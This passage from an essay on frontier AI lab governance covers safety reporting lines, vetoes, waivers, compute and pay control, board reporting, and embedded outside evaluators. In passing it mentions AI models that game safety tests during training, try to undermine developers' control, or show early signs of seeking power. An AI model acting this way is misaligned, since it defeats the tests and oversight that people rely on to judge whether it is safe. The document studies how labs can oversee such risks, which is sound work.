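Anthropic comes closest to having an independent check on releases, because its trustees gain nothing from a release and can change the board. But replacing directors is a slow and drastic way to stop one model. The trust can act faster by withholding approval of a Risk Report, but its approval is required only when an argument about rivals plays a "major role" in the decision to continue. The policy does not specify who decides whether it does. If the chief executive and the officer decide, they can avoid the trust's vote by using other arguments to justify continuing, much as NASA's shuttle programme made a piece of falling foam less urgent by reclassifying it.

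## Design choices for a frontier lab's organisation chart

Anyone setting up a frontier lab faces six choices that affect whether a safety concern can change a decision:

1. whom the head of safety reports to
2. who can veto training or a release
3. who grants waivers
4. who controls the safety staff's computing power, pay and promotion
5. how a concern reaches the board
6. who outside the company can look in

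Other industries already have a standard way of dividing up much of this work, and some of the new rules on AI follow it.

### The three lines model

The three lines model divides the people who deal with a company's risks into operating teams, risk staff and internal auditors. In an AI lab, the operating teams train the models, turn them into products and are responsible for keeping the risks low. Risk staff give them expert help, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors take no part in this work. They check whether the other two groups are doing it properly, and they report directly to the board. Most listed companies use the model, which is especially popular in finance.

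Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should also have internal auditors, since none of them seemed to have any. Directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. A head of internal audit tells them how far to trust the chief risk officer's assessment of how large a risk is.

When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it agreed that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". An internal auditor would look for this kind of fault. A board that heard only the report's conclusion would not have known how weak the evidence for it was.

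Schuett suggests that internal auditors could sit in on discussions of test results, because the people who test a model during training often helped to build it. Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety policy and take confidential reports from staff.

Schuett also describes the limits. Auditors slow decisions down and annoy people, and senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. Few people know both auditing and AI, and nobody has yet worked out good methods for auditing a frontier lab. The board also has to act on what the auditors find. A year before the Archegos loss, Credit Suisse's auditors identified several faults that the bank did not correct.

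### What companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On risk governance overall, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Highest score |
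|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Committee that advises management on risk | 10% | 90% | 90% (OpenAI) |
| Risk committee of the board | 25% | 90% | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 90% | 25% | 90% (Anthropic and G42) |

Anthropic had appointed a risk officer and OpenAI had set up advisory committees, but neither had done both. Eight of the 12 companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, scored zero for a risk officer. Meta scored 25% for advisory committees.

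These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also seem to reflect Anthropic's policy before its February 2026 rewrite.

### What the rules require

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Stelling and colleagues explain that these developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice and giving regulators a safety policy that meets the code's criteria.

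The safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) follows the three lines model closely. A large company that signs should have a board committee or similar independent body oversee severe risks, and make the executives who run research and products responsible for managing those risks. Another executive who does not run research or product development, such as a chief risk officer, should support and monitor that work. Someone such as a head of internal audit should check that the whole process works. OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Its head of safety now answers to a vice-president of research, so the company would presumably have to give the monitoring job to a different executive.

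California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy that also covers models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine may also encourage companies to write vague policies. The law lets companies choose their own internal structure, but it requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger, update the person who made the report every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

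The AI companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

### Whom the head of safety reports to

A head of safety who reports to the head of research learns about problems early and can get engineers to fix them, but loses most arguments with a boss who wants to go faster. Reporting to the chief executive instead gives safety the same standing as research and product, but it takes more of the chief executive's time and stops helping when the chief executive also wants to go faster.

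A head of safety who reports to a board committee is harder to silence. Evidence from banks weakly supports this option, since the few whose risk officers reported to the board did better in the financial crisis. But part-time directors can't supervise daily work, and executives may stop inviting the head of safety to meetings if they regard that person as the board's inspector.

Risk officers at large American banks must report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. A lab could copy this by having the chief executive direct the head of safety's work while a board committee approves that person's appointment, pay and dismissal. The lab would have to write down who decides what, or it could have the kind of confusion BP had at Macondo.

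A lab also needs to specify whether its safety officer makes decisions or challenges them. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which of these Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does. An officer who does both may have to check a decision they helped to make.

### Who can veto training or a release

The companies in the study were much better at describing how they make release decisions than at assigning someone to challenge those decisions. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for their decision procedures, but seven scored 10% or less for having anyone who could challenge management.

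OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group earned the highest score for an advisory committee, yet the company's leaders can decide without it. Advice takes few resources and rarely delays anything, but leaders can stop asking for it when time is short. Requiring two people to approve a decision is stronger, provided that they have different goals and the lab has decided what happens when they disagree. A board veto is stronger still, but directors may be reluctant to use it because the company may have announced the launch by the time they hear of a fault.

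A lab also has to decide whether the veto covers training. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. It argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in. A veto over training would cover such cases, but using it costs more because expensive computers may stand idle, so a lab may be tempted to let the run continue while people investigate. It could reduce the cost by scheduling reviews at points where the run has to stop anyway.

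### Who grants waivers

In the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, the manager who wants a submarine back at sea can't waive a technical requirement. Under the OpenAI policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, leadership is responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", so the people who want to launch a model may also decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

A lab could instead let the head of safety grant waivers, or a board committee for the most serious risks. Either would need enough technical staff to judge each request, and waiting for decisions on small requests would sometimes delay harmless work. A busy safety office might start approving almost everything, as NASA did with the shuttle's critical parts. An expiry date on each waiver would at least force someone to look at it again.

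A company can also avoid asking for a waiver by changing the rule. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's policy and found that the later one replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The later version also let the company justify a release partly by comparing the added risk with the risk from competitors' models. xAI had changed many instances of "would" to "may" in its policy. Some of these changes may reflect experience, but neither company published a clear explanation. Anthropic did publish its reasons for dropping its promise to pause on its own. Whoever grants waivers should probably also have to approve changes to the rules, especially those made shortly before a launch.

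### Who controls computing power, pay and promotion

Safety staff need computing power to run tests, and at most labs they compete for it with the people training the next model. A chief executive could reserve some for them, which should be a percentage of the lab's current total. A fixed amount would become a smaller share as the lab acquired more. OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team had this weakness, because it covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023.

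Computers reserved for safety tests may sit idle between them. If a lab reserves 4% of its computing power and safety staff use a quarter of that reserve on an average day, the lab wastes 3%. It could instead let researchers use the whole reserve, provided they return it within a day when safety staff ask. But testers who keep interrupting their colleagues' experiments may begin to ask less often.

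A lab needs to consider who controls safety staff's pay and promotion as well as who they report to. Boeing's engineers got new managers on paper, but their old supervisors still influenced their pay. NASA's programmes decided how many safety engineers to fund. A lab could have safety staff sit with researchers every day while the head of safety sets their pay and decides promotions. The head of safety would then know less about each person's work than the research managers do, and would be tempted to ask those managers for their opinion. Relying too heavily on that opinion would give the research managers back much of their influence.

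Shares are harder to deal with because many AI companies give them to almost everyone. Paying safety staff more in cash and less in shares would weaken their interest in a fast launch, but it might make the jobs less attractive to good researchers if the company's value is rising quickly.

### How a concern reaches the board

Boards usually hear about risk through the chief executive. This is quick, and it gives directors a single account from the person who knows the whole business, but a chief executive who has already rejected an objection may not pass it on. Regular meetings between a board committee and the head of safety, with no other executives present, would give directors a second account. Directors would still not hear about a concern that stops several levels lower down, as the warnings about Archegos did.

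Staff need a way to report safety concerns without going through their managers. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An internal auditor could take the report to the board. Because the auditor already works for the company, the engineer would not have to reveal dangerous technical details to an outsider.

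More reporting routes can also cause the "assurance fatigue" that Schuett warns of, in which directors receive so many separate reports that they miss gaps between them. A committee could instead ask for a short list of unresolved disagreements, with each side's best argument and a deadline for each decision. Managers might respond by recording fewer disagreements, so an auditor should sometimes ask junior staff whether the list is complete.

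### Who outside can look in

Anthropic gave METR employee-like access because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, some of which could help attackers or competitors. It wants evaluators to study that information and publish their conclusions. Evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, and METR took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's first team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews.

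The terms on which METR reviews Anthropic's risk reporting have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed part of the company's August report using only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

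It used that right heavily on METR's November study of the pace of its research. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that it could also tell readers which findings depended on missing evidence. Deeper access therefore led to a more informed report that outsiders were less able to check.

OpenAI's four assessors have different tasks. Apollo Research is looking for attempts by models to undermine their developers' control. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire is examining the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*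 (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggested that Goodfire's role looked more like contract work.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and access | Six people with employee-like access | Six people for four months, with limited access | Six-week pilot from early December, with access to selected models and tests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |
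| What the assessors can reveal about redactions | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Altman promised in September that OpenAI's assessors would get employee-like access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried engineer therefore can't easily raise concerns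 privately with the assessors. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Other labs could copy the reporting arrangement in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to that committee. OpenAI can therefore keep information from competitors while the directors who can stop a release still see it.

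Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it might last until after the launch.

None of these outsiders can stop anything. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The point about authority is hard to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't end its supervisor's access. A law could give evaluators a permanent right of access, though a government would then have to choose them and protect what they learn.

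### A failed test a week before launch

Suppose a lab's policy forbids releasing a model if attackers can get past its safeguards in more than 2% of attempts. A week before launch, testers succeed in 6 of 100 attempts. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of six or more successes would be only about 1.5%.

Researchers who know the model argue that two of the six cases produced nothing an attacker could use, which leaves four. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of four or more successes would be about 14%, so the model might still meet the limit. Another 400 attempts would take two days, compared with three weeks for a repair, and would do much to settle the question, since a 2% rate would produce about 8 successes and a 5% rate about 20.

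**Safety under research.** The head of research hears the result within an hour, and by Tuesday the engineers who trained the model have found the cause, which may save a few days on the repair. But the head of research has promised the launch and also decides whether to accept the new count, which leaves out two cases. The chief executive receives a report that the model scored 4 in 100, within the margin of error. Nobody has lied, and the researchers may be right about the two cases, but nobody outside research knows that the first count was six or that more attempts could have tested the researchers' explanation.

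**Safety under the chief executive.** The head of safety presents the six successes, and the head of research argues for four. The chief executive asks for 400 more attempts and has someone outside both teams mark them. On Thursday the testers report 19 successes, or nearly 5%. The chief executive can now delay the launch, release the model without the features that make attacks easier, or grant a waiver and take personal responsibility. The head of safety has no one else to appeal to if the chief executive grants the waiver. Because the safety team sits outside research, it may also have received the model late, and with earlier access it might have found the fault a month sooner.

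**Safety under the board.** The lab can't launch until the model passes or a board committee approves a waiver, so any delay favours the people who want to wait. The committee can't meet until Thursday, and its members have an hour for a subject most of them don't know well. They ask for the extra attempts and get the results on Saturday. With 19 successes, they hold the model for three weeks even though the chief executive disagrees. The launch could easily have slipped even if the model had passed. If this happens often, research managers may start sharing less with the safety team.

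The first of these charts would work much better with a rule that the chief executive and the board committee always receive the original count, along with any later corrections. The rule would be easy to add because nobody would have to change managers.

### Objections to giving safety staff more power

AI companies have no requirements for much of what worries them that are comparable to the Navy's standards for the thickness of a submarine's pipes. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may also do well on a safety test because it learned to game the test during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in words, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person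 guiding each step. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model has reached that level.

This is a good reason not to expect a technical authority at a lab to work as it does in the Navy. But some requirements don't depend on knowing how much risk is safe. A lab can require its staff to choose the test and the pass mark before they see the results, to report missing survey answers as missing, and to let someone else repeat the work. METR criticised Anthropic's February report on procedural grounds like these, even though it agreed with the conclusion. A lab may still follow all these procedures and test for the wrong thing. Nine of the 12 policies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero for commitments to look for unknown kinds of risk.

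Separate teams may also lack information, which is why OpenAI's Mark Chen wanted safety staff involved earlier. Apollo Research makes a similar argument about outsiders, but concludes that they need deeper access rather than less independence. A lab can apply the same idea internally by giving safety staff automatic access to training records, test results and internal discussions, so that they don't have to ask the people they are checking. Safety staff will still need friendly relations with researchers to learn which test results look odd to an expert, and a veto may strain those relations.

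The hardest objection is that a careful lab's delay may help a less careful rival. Suppose releasing the model on time would create a 3% chance of a serious attack, and repairing it first would reduce that to 1%. Suppose also that a careless rival taking the lead would add five percentage points to the chance of a disaster of similar size. The repair lowers the risk by two points, so the delay is worthwhile unless it makes the rival at least 40 percentage points more likely to take the lead. A three-week delay to one release would seldom have that large an effect, especially if research continues in the meantime, but a long pause in training might.

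Whether competitors' behaviour justifies a launch depends on the estimates used, and someone who wants to launch can always find numbers that support it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all had policy clauses that let them consider competitors' behaviour. If each lab lowers its safeguards because another has, this argument can justify a steady decline across the industry. A lab that uses it should therefore write down its estimates before the decision and have someone with no stake in the launch review them.
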